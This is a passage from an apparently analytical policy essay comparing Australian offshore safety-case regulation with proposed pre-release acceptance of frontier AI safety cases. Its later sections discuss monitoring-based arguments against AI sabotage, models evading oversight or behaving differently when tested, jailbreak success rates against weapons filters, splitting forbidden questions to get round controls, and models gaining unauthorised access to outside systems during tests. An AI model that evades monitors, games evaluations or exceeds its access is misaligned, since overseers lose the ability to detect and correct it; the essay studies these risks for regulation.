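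Better evidence has been slow to emerge. Britain's database of offshore oil and gas leaks began in October 1992, only seven months before its safety case regulations took effect in May 1993, so there is almost no earlier data to compare with the later figures. Australia's 1999 review had run into the same problem.

Comparisons between countries are more encouraging for safety cases. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster reported in *Deep Water* (2011) that from 2004 to 2009, deaths per hour worked offshore were more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones. Many of the same companies worked in both, so differences between companies are unlikely to explain the whole gap. At the time, the US relied mainly on detailed rules and did not require safety cases.

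But many of those deaths were in ordinary accidents, and the two regions differed in many other ways. The American regulator also collected oil revenue, the kind of conflict of roles that Cullen had condemned in Britain. The European figures also include Norway, which expects companies to analyse and manage their own risks but does not have a regulator formally accept a safety case as Britain does. The comparison therefore supports the broader approach of making companies responsible for their risks under a strong regulator, but it does not show that formal acceptance adds anything.

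In *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, a 2017 report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reviewed the wider evidence on assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system has some important property, such as safety. They examined more than 50 sources and interviewed practitioners in several industries. The practitioners described plausible benefits, such as making engineers state assumptions they would otherwise leave unspoken, but most of the support came from experience and expert opinion. That sort of benefit would be easier to test in a controlled comparison than whether safety cases prevent disasters. Researchers could give two groups of engineers the same design with known faults, ask only one group to write a safety case, and count how many faults each group found.

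## Time, staff and legal power for a frontier AI regulator

NOPSEMA's record shows that a public agency can decide each year on about a hundred safety cases before the dangerous work begins, though it does not show whether safety cases prevent disasters. Some researchers want regulators to decide on safety cases in advance for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers are the companies that build these models.

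Buhl, Sett and colleagues point out in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that regulators in the nuclear, offshore and rail industries must approve a safety case before they license a facility. They conclude that safety cases also suit frontier AI, because the technology changes quickly, developers know more about it than governments do, and only a handful of well-funded companies would have to comply. Their offshore example is British. No published work on AI regulation seems to draw on NOPSEMA, so nobody has defended or criticised the Australian comparison in detail.

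An argument from NOPSEMA's example needs three premises about institutions:

1. A regulator can decide within a time that developers can bear.
2. It can hire enough competent assessors and pay them through a levy.
3. The law can forbid the release of a model without an accepted safety case, and the regulator will sometimes refuse.

The argument also assumes that an assessor could judge the evidence about an AI model, which is a separate question.

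### AI law on releases at the end of 2026

None of the main American or European rules requires a regulator to accept anything before a developer releases a model.

| Rule | What it asks of a developer around a release | Must a regulator accept anything first? |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Nothing compulsory. A developer may give the government early access. | No, though officials have held back releases in practice |
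| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and report serious incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same as California, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | No. The auditor checks compliance and does not clear releases. |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and keep it secure | No |
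| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Use outside evaluators, with exceptions, and report on the model to the European AI Office | No |

California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, much of California's law codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but the final act is much closer to California's.

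In Illinois, a developer must publish its report before or when it deploys the model, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It does not have to wait for a reply. Developers must also be audited every year, starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. A model could therefore be on sale for months before an auditor looks at how the developer handled it. Neither California nor New York requires an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

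CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that the European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than the American ones. The voluntary code calls for outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find suitable experts. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but the Act does not require developers to get the Commission's consent before release.

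The American federal position is the most confusing. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, sets up a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", so the government may get access well before the public launch. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

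Ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. CSIS describes a directive that blocked access for people who were not US citizens. This removed the models from public use, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, 19 days later, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the government had cleared a broad launch. American developers may therefore have to wait for permission, even though no statute requires it and no public rule explains how to get it.

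Australia has not applied its offshore approach to AI. In December 2025 the government confirmed that it would drop the mandatory safeguards it had proposed in 2024, and its new AI Safety Institute can advise but not enforce, according to *Three questions to ask before you trust an AI safety claim*.

### Deciding in a time that developers can bear

NOPSEMA's time limits are 90 days for a new safety case and 30 for a revised one. Coincidentally, an earlier draft of Trump's executive order on AI testing gave the government 90 days with each model, and the signed version cut this to 30, according to a commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

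Leading developers release models often. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and had released Fable by June. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, published results for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in October, and Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. That is at least four launches in about seven months, or one every ten weeks. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in late June and GPT-6.2 in mid-November, 20 weeks apart. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October but shelved it after the tests.

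A 30-day assessment fits easily between launches like these, but a 90-day assessment is longer than Anthropic's average gap between launches. This matters less if assessments can overlap, because each model would reach the public three months later but the number released each year would stay the same. A regulator that assessed one model at a time from each developer could finish four a year while Anthropic launched five. NOPSEMA's policy of not assessing two revisions at once would therefore work badly for AI.

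The best argument against the first premise is that NOPSEMA's time limits cover only its first response, and the whole wait can reach eight months if the operator has to resubmit. By then a developer working at Anthropic's pace would have three newer models ready. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, acknowledges that no developer's lead lasts longer than a year, so the acceptable delay may be quite short.

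It proposes that the regulator would authorise training in advance, then agree with the developer on the safety requirements and tests while the model was still being trained, leaving only the tests and the final check for the end. Australia's design notification scheme works on a similar principle, and NOPSEMA may also draw up a plan for dealing with an operator from first contact until work begins. Buhl and colleagues also want developers to begin the safety case during development.

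Many launches are updates to an earlier model and might qualify for the shorter limit of 30 days. But an updated model may have abilities that the earlier one lacked, and the developer may discover them only through testing. The regulator would have to look at the test results before deciding whether to apply the 30-day or the 90-day limit.

OpenAI waited 12 days for the clearance of GPT-5.6 and gave up the October launch of GPT-6.1 altogether. These cases suggest that developers can tolerate a wait of about a month, at least when competitors face the same rule. NOPSEMA's record is weaker evidence that a regulator could reliably finish within a month. The 2014 audit found that NOPSEMA took an average of 49.5 days to assess revised safety cases, and NOPSEMA has not published comparable figures since.

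### Hiring assessors and paying for them

An AI regulator would have far fewer safety cases to assess than NOPSEMA, which received 109 from operators in 2025. The Center for American Progress names three companies with a clear lead (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and five others developing frontier models, including two in China. If each launched five models a year, with one safety case per model, the regulator would receive 15 from the three leaders, or 40 from all eight.

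NOPSEMA budgets for about 61 safety staff, or roughly half a staff-year for each safety case, including inspections and other work. The same number of people could spend about four staff-years on each AI launch if there were 15 a year, or one and a half if there were 40. The extra time matters because a frontier model may be much harder to assess than a change to an offshore platform.

The number of cases could grow quickly, however, if the law defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that training a model with the abilities implied by its proposed threshold, which cost more than $150 million in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. A fixed threshold would eventually cover anyone with a few chips, but raising it over time might exempt dangerous models. The three American state laws limit their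 main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which reduces the number of cases but would miss a small company with a dangerous model. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* recommends using computing power only as a first screen, alongside tests of what the model can do.

Pay is a bigger obstacle, because a frontier AI regulator would have to compete with offers unlike any NOPSEMA has faced. NOPSEMA's regulatory specialists earn the equivalent of about US$150,000 to US$170,000, at 65 US cents to the Australian dollar. In 2025 Anthropic often advertised salaries of US$300,000 or more for research engineers, excluding shares. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that year that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of US$100 million.

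Recruitment would be difficult for reasons besides money. *Certified Safe* reports that only about 5 per cent of people with doctorates in AI work in government. In a survey it cites, people with AI doctorates ranked government below universities and industry for colleagues, career growth and freedom to pursue research interests. An AI regulator would also recruit from a handful of companies, so many of its best candidates would have worked for a developer whose models they would assess, or would own shares in one.

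A levy could at least fund the regulator. Suppose it employed 100 people at a cost of US$1 million each, including offices and computing. If there were 40 launches to share the cost, each would be charged $2.5 million, or 2.5 per cent of the cost of training a $100 million model. Buhl and colleagues accept that a regulator may have to pay unusually high salaries. America's drug regulator already gets slightly more than half its budget for medical product safety from company fees. Illinois will charge large developers proportional fees to run its AI law, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

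But a levy on so few companies would make the regulator's budget depend heavily on each one, a problem NOPSEMA does not have. Even a floating gas plant supplies only about 2.5 per cent of NOPSEMA's levy income. If three developers shared the cost equally, the regulator could lose a third of its budget when one of them closed or moved away. A fixed annual charge and a reserve fund would help. Developers should also owe the charge whether or not the regulator accepts their safety cases, whereas NOPSEMA's levy on a new facility starts only on acceptance.

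Some possible assessors are already working inside the developers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

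These evaluators know the models and have experience disagreeing with the people who build them. A regulator could hire them, or use them as Australia uses validators, to check particular claims in a safety case. Using them as validators would have the same weakness as in Australia, because the company being checked chooses the validator. There are also only six of them, so a regulator that hired them all would have a tenth as many safety staff as NOPSEMA and would leave Anthropic without its outside examiners.

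The US government also has some experience through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to CSIS. The second premise is therefore plausible for a small regulator with special pay rules. NOPSEMA is better evidence for the levy and the higher pay than for the supply of staff, because offshore engineering had decades to train people.

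### Forbidding release, and being willing to refuse

A legislature could copy Australia's ban on working without an accepted safety case and apply it to AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed licences for the riskiest models, and OpenAI publicly supported licensing that year. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments.

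In September 2026, US senators were negotiating a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The duty of care resembles an Australian operator's general safety duty, and the blocking power resembles a prohibition notice. But a power to block is weaker than a requirement for acceptance, because it lets a company release a model when officials are too busy or unsure to act. American courts have also not settled how far the constitutional protection of free speech covers AI models, so a company could challenge a ban on release on grounds that an oil company would not have.

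A ban on release may also come too late. A gas platform cannot explode before there is gas on it, but a model can do harm before its public launch if someone steals it or the developer uses it internally. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested that governments might have to license development as well as deployment. The Australian rules offer a partial precedent because they let NOPSEMA accept a safety case for some stages only. An AI law could require acceptance for training, then internal use, then release. However, internal use of a model is much easier to hide from inspectors than the start of a platform's installation.

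The hardest part of the third premise is whether the regulator would refuse a safety case. About one assessment in six at NOPSEMA ends without acceptance. At that rate, 40 AI launches a year would lead to about seven refusals. After a refusal, an offshore facility can usually keep running under its old safety case, and AI customers could similarly keep using the previous model. Refusal is therefore less disruptive than withdrawing a model that businesses already depend on, which makes it more credible. NOPSEMA has been much slower to use its harsher powers, as with the *Northern Endeavour*.

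A critic could answer that refusing an offshore safety case is easy because the gas will still be there later. If NOPSEMA rejects a platform's safety case, no foreign rival can take the field, and the operator can try again next year. An AI developer delayed by three months may lose customers for good, and its government may fear losing a military advantage. An AI regulator would face pressure from ministers and generals that NOPSEMA has never had to resist.

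The events of June 2026 show that a government worried about security will sometimes stop a leading model anyway, but not that an independent agency would stop one because its safety case was weak. An agency as independent of ministers as NOPSEMA might do so, but a government probably wouldn't give up control over frontier AI, especially if it had just begun to exercise it.

### The case against prior acceptance

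One objection to the recent American restrictions, which would also apply to an AI regulator like NOPSEMA, is that delay helps competitors abroad. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releases threatened to slow American innovation and let Chinese rivals win, both in developing models and in selling them overseas. Unlike an oil company, which cannot move an Australian field, an AI developer can train its models in a country with easier rules, and customers can buy from someone else.

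A law can reduce this problem by covering every model sold in a country, wherever the developer trained it. The EU AI Act does this, and Australia similarly requires a safety case for a platform built in a foreign shipyard once it arrives in Commonwealth waters. Open models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to control this way. The US framework excludes open models, including advanced Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Acceptance before release would matter most for open models, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy.

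Other critics object to the secrecy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. The commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* called it "egregious" to classify the details of a supposedly voluntary system, arguing that the public and the developers' employees had a right to know how it worked.

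NOPSEMA's system partly addresses this complaint, because operators can read the criteria in advance and learn why a safety case failed. But the public sees neither the safety cases nor the reasons. If an AI regulator copied this system, everyone except the developers would have to take its decisions on trust. The regulator could publish more, as Illinois will do with its audits, although some details of dangerous abilities would have to stay secret.

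The objection about power is the most serious. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) argues that a regulatory choke point becomes a tool of political power. The Center for American Progress, which supports stronger AI rules, describes how an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. It could also hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. The center wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court.

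Fixed criteria and an independent chief executive would make such favouritism harder, but copying NOPSEMA would not fully solve the problem, because one person holds all its powers and operators cannot appeal a rejection on its engineering merits. That may be tolerable for gas platforms, but an AI regulator would need a proper appeal because the technology could affect elections and wars. Buhl and colleagues suggest an appeals process or regular audits of the reviewing body.

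Prior acceptance could concentrate power in companies too. *Certified Safe* notes that regulators tend to approve products faster when they come from large, established producers, and that a small company may not be able to afford the process. It proposes subsidies for newcomers, which a levy on the largest developers could fund.

Some opponents would rather rely on transparency. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a good argument against detailed rules, but Barrell made a similar one about offshore platforms in 1996 to support safety cases, because they let the company choose its own methods. AEI's position conflicts with safety cases over whether the developer should have to wait for the regulator's answer. Publishing a safety framework takes almost no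 time and lets outsiders criticise it. If they find a serious fault, though, the model may already be in use, and the government then has to withdraw the model in a hurry, as it did in June 2026.

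## Whether an assessor could judge a frontier AI safety case

A regulator with enough time, staff and legal power would still have to tell a sound AI safety case from a weak one. The argument from NOPSEMA's example therefore needs four more premises, numbered here after the three about institutions:

4. A developer can list the main ways its model could cause a catastrophe.
5. The developer can show, with evidence, that it controls each of them to an agreed level.
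6. The model stays close to the version the regulator assessed, or changes to it trigger a revision.
7. Independent experts can check the evidence.

| Premise | Offshore item | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Hazards | A gas leak near the living quarters | A user who wants the model's help to make a chemical weapon |
| 5. Evidence | A shutdown valve's test record | A test of the model or its filters |
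| 6. Changes | A modified platform | An updated model |
| 7. Checking | A validator of structures | An outside evaluator |

### What a frontier AI safety case contains

Buhl and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Its four parts are the scope, the objectives, the arguments and the evidence. As in Australia, the reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the company has to show otherwise.

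Buhl and colleagues sketch an example safety case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use online. They do not claim that a case like this would be good enough. The scope describes the model, its safeguards and who has access. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million a year. The developer argues that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because its abilities fall short of certain limits. The evidence includes test results, expert opinion on where the limits should be, and reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave.

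This is an "inability" argument. A developer could argue instead that its safeguards would stop a capable model from doing harm ("control"), that the model reliably behaves well without them ("trustworthiness"), or that other AI systems have checked it ("deference"). In 2024 Buhl and colleagues expected developers to begin with inability arguments, which would stop being valid as models improved. The methods for supporting the other three arguments were much less developed.

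That change has begun. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, so for those weapons Anthropic now has to rely on safeguards. It still makes an inability argument about new kinds of weapon because it judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model cannot replace rare experts.

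### What developers have published

Anthropic's risk reports are the nearest things to full safety cases. The first was a trial run about sabotage by its Opus 4 and 4.1 models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk as very low but not fully negligible. METR (2025) reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was low. During the review, METR followed up on the arguments and obtained further evidence, partly in writing and partly in conversation, and both organisations revised their documents. NOPSEMA's requests for further information work in much the same way, except that an operator's written answers can become binding.

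Anthropic followed the trial with wider reports in February and August 2026. The 186-page August report covers sabotage and other harmful acts by the models themselves, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. It describes the situation as of 15 July, a month before publication. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which draws on older safety-critical industries, describes a safety case as a document that engineers develop from the start of a system's design until its retirement, whereas Anthropic's reports are closer to periodic snapshots.

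In its safety case guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

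One of OpenAI's guidelines goes further than Australian law. A colleague who did not help write the safety case must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and the training team must respond, according to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report. Several senior leaders can each veto the training run. The guideline directly addresses Leveson's worry about confirmation bias, although everyone involved works for OpenAI.

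### One argument, step by step

In *Risk Report: August 2026*, Anthropic sets out eight main claims about misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. Part of the fifth claim concerns a model that Anthropic's own staff are using. If the model tries to do damage that people could still reverse, Anthropic argues, staff will probably stop it before a catastrophe. The argument has four steps:

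1. A model that tries to do harm will probably try several times.
2. Many of those attempts will happen where Anthropic monitors the model.
3. The monitoring will probably detect at least one.
4. Once staff know about one attempt, they will probably prevent the catastrophe.

The first three steps are easy to quantify, though the numbers below are invented. If the model makes *n* attempts, Anthropic monitors a share *m* of them, and the monitor detects a share *d* of the monitored attempts, the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − (1 − *md*)^*n*, assuming each attempt has the same independent chance of detection.

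| Assumptions (illustrative) | Chance of detecting at least one attempt |
|---|---|
| Five attempts, 80% monitored, monitor detects half | 92% |
| One attempt, otherwise the same | 40% |
| Five attempts, but only 20% monitored | 41% |
| Five attempts, 80% monitored, monitor detects one in ten | 34% |

An assessor would have questions about every step. Why expect several attempts, when a single hidden software flaw might be enough to do the damage? How does Anthropic know that its list of monitored systems is complete? Did it measure the detection rate on staged misbehaviour, which may be clumsier than real misbehaviour? How long do staff take to respond to an alert overnight? OpenAI's guidelines partly address the last question, because they have training pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

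The hardest question is whether a model could sabotage work only when nobody is monitoring it. If it can recognise those times, the third row of the table is more realistic than the first. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the abilities needed to evade oversight. Much of the rest of its argument depends on that claim, because a lack of detected sabotage is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden it. Anthropic lists the possibility that it has underestimated these abilities among the report's limitations.

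*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of the argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

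METR's review of an earlier argument shows more clearly what an assessor can find. In its *Risk Report: February 2026*, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. It relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

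NOPSEMA might well have refused a safety case like that even though the conclusion was right, because an operator has to demonstrate its conclusion in the document. The review is encouraging for anyone who wants AI safety cases assessed, because competent outsiders found specific faults in the reasoning and could explain how to fix them.

### Listing the hazards

Engineers listing possible gas leaks on a platform have a finite task because they know where the gas is and can follow every pipe on a drawing. Publishing the list also does not change the physics of an explosion. A general-purpose model has no equivalent drawing, and people use it for almost anything. Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually.

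Unlike a gas leak, some AI misuse is also planned to get round the controls. For example, a user who wants a weapon may split a forbidden question into ten that look innocent. The AI developer therefore has to list what people might try as well as what might break.

Developers have started listing hazards. The 2025 trial report listed nine routes from sabotage to catastrophe, such as poisoning the data used to train later models, and the August 2026 report lists eight. Anthropic's seventh claim is that its list is sufficient, which it supports mainly by describing how carefully its staff considered the possibilities. An offshore operator can offer the same kind of evidence, but it can also compare its list with decades of accidents on similar platforms.

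An assessor can still catch an omission. METR pointed out that the February argument overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. Records of misuse can also help an assessor find omissions. Anthropic (2026) published case studies of malicious use that it had disrupted over eight months, in seven areas including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. An assessor could reasonably ask why hacking has no threat model of its own in the August risk report, although Anthropic tests for it separately.

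NOPSEMA's experience partly supports this premise. NOPSEMA regularly accepts safety cases even though no operator can prove its list of hazards is complete. A law could limit an AI list to catastrophes, just as Australia's formal safety assessment leaves out falls from ladders. But the Australian lists work because offshore facilities resemble one another and their hazards are mostly familiar. They are therefore little evidence that anyone can list the hazards of a new kind of machine.

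### Showing that the controls work

The shutdown valves in the compressor example had to close at least 98 times in 100. AI safeguards have failure rates too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the chance that one attempt to trick a model into helping with chemical weapons will succeed. In November 2026 that chance was 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

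The first figure looks better than the valve's 2 per cent, but the two are not comparable. The operator expected a serious leak once in 100 years, so the valves would rarely have to work. An attacker can try again immediately. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the results would be:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 1.4% | Chance of at least one success at 5.7% |
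|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 44% |
| 50 | 51% | 95% |

Real attempts are not independent, because some attackers learn from their failures while others give up or lose their accounts. An attacker who succeeded as in the test would also still have much to do before having a working weapon. The failure rate therefore doesn't give an assessor two things they would need to know: how quickly the developer blocks a persistent attacker and how much the forbidden answer would help.

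A good test result also means little if the safeguard is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters Anthropic used to block help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations. Offshore, this would count as losing a safety-critical control measure. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August report. A commentary on that report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company then changed its earlier risk rating for known weapons.

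Tests of what a model can do have a different weakness. The same commentary notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have "saturated", meaning that models now score too high for the tests to measure further progress. A developer cannot use a saturated test to show that its model remains below a dangerous limit. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

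Models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, a problem with no offshore parallel. A valve closes in the same way whether or not an inspector is there. Leading models increasingly recognise tests, and this seems to have influenced the model's behaviour in a substantial share of Anthropic's recent test transcripts. Anthropic reports how often this happens but, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour. The effect could be harmless, but if it makes models behave better in tests than in use, running more tests of the same kind won't fix the problem.

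Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, thinks it is too early in the field's development to talk about auditing. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on the published tests. This is a stronger objection to trustworthiness arguments than to control arguments, because an assessor can check whether a filter is running, and how often it fails, without knowing what the model is disposed to do.

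NOPSEMA's record provides almost no evidence about whether an assessor could judge a frontier AI safety case. It shows that specialists can judge evidence about valves, steel and maintenance, but NOPSEMA's assessors have never had to judge equipment that might behave differently during a test than in normal use.

### How low is low enough?

Showing that risk is below "an agreed level" is a separate problem. Buhl and colleagues give an example limit of one event in ten million years of operation. By the same calculation that applied to the offshore accident record, the developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event to show that the rate was below this limit. It would therefore have to argue from the model's design and safeguards instead.

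A law could use ALARP instead, and Buhl and colleagues note that other industries combine it with fixed limits. Risks above an upper limit are unacceptable, risks below a lower limit need no further action, and the company must reduce any risk in between as far as is reasonably practicable. But ALARP requires at least a rough estimate of the risk. Suppose again that an averted death is worth $5 million. An assessor still couldn't compare a safety measure's cost with its benefit without estimating how much the measure reduces the risk of death.

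| Assumed risk from the model (illustrative) | Expected deaths a year | Yearly benefit of removing the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million chance of 1,000 deaths | 0.0001 | $500 |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths | 1,000 | $5 billion |

A safeguard costing $100 million a year would be absurd on the first estimate and compulsory on the second. The two estimates of its benefit differ by a factor of ten million, and an assessor has no failure record with which to judge which is closer to the truth. In the compressor example, a tenfold error in the leak rate was enough to matter.

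What an AI developer could count as a sacrifice under the ALARP test is also unsettled. Offshore, the sacrifice is mostly money and time. An AI developer would want to count customers lost to a faster rival, and perhaps the benefits the public would miss while the model was delayed, but no court has decided whether those count. Offshore assessors can also compare an operator's measures with good practice elsewhere in the industry, whereas good practice in AI changes every few months.

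A comparative rule, such as a requirement that a new model be no riskier than the one it replaces, would be easier to apply. Safety cases for self-driving cars often use such a rule, comparing the car with a human driver. The rule would still need an acceptable starting point. The British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) puts defining the harms and the acceptable risks first in its list of gaps in AI regulation. Australia's offshore regime shows that a regulator can work for decades without a numerical risk limit, but it does not fill that gap, because NOPSEMA and its operators share a body of engineering practice that gives "reasonably practicable" most of its meaning.

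### When the model changes

If an operator adds a compressor, most of the platform stays the same, so the operator's engineers can work out which pipes, alarms and escape routes it affects. NOPSEMA can then assess a revision covering only those parts. Further training, however, may change a model's behaviour in areas the developer did not mean to touch. In the August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

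AI models also change faster than offshore platforms. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 18 days after it published the August report. Instead of writing a new report, it updated its assessment in the system card, the document it publishes with each model, and kept the "low" rating for misalignment risk. For the 5.2 models in November, it presented the misalignment risk as a change from its earlier assessment, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls a "delta". An offshore operator does much the same when it revises part of a safety case.

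Developers have also adopted triggers that resemble Australia's. Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it publishes a risk report every three to six months. OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must also revise them if further training changes a model's abilities or a new connection to other software raises the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

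Buhl and colleagues suggest another method, building a margin into the first assessment. In their sketch, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and connect it to tools, and for extra training that uses up to a tenth of the original computing power. The developer must write a new safety case once the model exceeds either allowance. The regulator would then avoid having to assess many small revisions. But computing power, though easy to measure, does not reliably show how dangerous a model is, so the method would work badly if a small amount of training produced a large change.

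People other than the developer can also change the risk. A hacker may publish a new way round the filters, or a business may connect the model to machinery that the developer has never seen. Developers do not currently supply a safety case for the model itself, but *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that customers would benefit from one, which they could use to argue that their own systems are safe.

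The Australian record supports the second half of this premise better than any other part of the argument about evidence. Operators revise their safety cases far more often than they write new ones, which shows that a regulator can work mainly by assessing revisions. The *Northern Endeavour* shows the risk of relying on companies to notice when old assumptions no longer hold. The first half of the premise is harder to support, because a model that gets a successor every ten weeks does not stay close to what anyone assessed.

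### Who would check the evidence?

Outside evaluators do substantial work. Besides reviewing Anthropic's reports, METR ran a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's requests for material have also improved the evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic's first search missed one of these cases, and staff found the missing records while preparing material for METR.

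It is more doubtful whether METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is "not meaningfully independent", has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of these METR staff.

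The terms of outside reviews vary. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's October review of the misalignment argument, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. For the November review of automated research, METR had much more access, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

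METR's conclusions are some evidence against the charge that it merely goes along with Anthropic. It called the February evidence inadequate and publicly disagreed about the warning threshold. But it has agreed each time that the overall risk was low, as either an honest reviewer of fairly safe models or a reviewer friendly to Anthropic would probably do.

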